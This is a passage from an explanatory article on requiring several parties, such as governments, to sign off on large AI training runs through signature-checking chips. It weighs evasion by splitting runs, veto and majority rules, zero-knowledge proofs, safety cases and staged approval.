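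A developer could also split one large training run into many small ones without altering the chips, much as an agent might split a $2.4 million payment. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. To prevent such splitting, the authorities would have to add up computing across sites and over time, which is becoming harder as developers learn to train models on widely scattered chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by the standards of the leading developers, but the methods are improving.

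Another gap is that chips already in use do not check for signatures. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The authorities would first have to find those chips.

### What if the parties disagree?

Sastry and colleagues think joint control can both spread and concentrate power. It makes it harder for one developer to impose a risk on everyone else, but if every party has to sign, any one of them can block a technology that might benefit millions of people. They note that well-meant vetoes in other fields have held up progress, sometimes towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

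A majority rule reduces this problem, but if six of ten governments are enough, for example, they can approve a run that the other four consider dangerous. Choosing k therefore requires a separate judgment about whether that is worse than blocking a useful run.

The rule also has to specify how to count a missing answer. Counting it as a refusal lets a government block a run by doing nothing, while counting it as consent means a government that needs more time loses its vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that licences could renew automatically in normal conditions, with refusals reserved for high-risk cases. This would let research continue, but an automatic renewal would not show that anyone had reviewed the run.

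Many governments may reject the idea because it lets foreign powers disable chips in their territory. Dividing that power among several countries might make it more acceptable. Ansari notes that researchers have suggested such arrangements but have not designed them in detail. Sastry and colleagues give only a general answer to the worry about vetoes, which is that whether the policy is desirable will depend on its details. That is reasonable, but the objection remains unanswered until somebody supplies those details.

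### Can the approvers judge a training run?

A training run is harder to check before approval than a payment, which an officer can compare with an invoice and a contract. The person approving the run has to judge a model that does not exist yet, and the developer may want to keep its methods secret.

Sastry and colleagues propose to address concerns about secrecy by limiting what approvers see. Developers might also use zero-knowledge proofs to show, without revealing how the model works, that a run will stay below an agreed amount of computing, for example. Sastry and colleagues say this needs more research.

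Even with complete openness, the approvers would not know what the model will be able to do because, as Belfield observes, developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training it. He suggests that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the training run is acceptably safe, for independent assessors to review. In time, regulators might approve runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield expects the extra work to be modest, since developers already plan these expensive runs carefully.

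Rocket engineers know much more about how rockets fail than AI researchers know about how models fail. Scher and Thiergart say that the science of testing models is still in its early stages, and that AI safety is too poorly understood for a detailed discussion of safety cases.

The approvers could rely less on predictions if they approved a training run in stages. They would license a tenth of the computing, test the partly trained model, and then decide whether to license more. Belfield also envisages independent tests during training, and chips with a limited allowance would stop automatically at the end of each stage. But each stage would give everyone with a veto another chance to block the run, and Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss risks that nobody has thought of.
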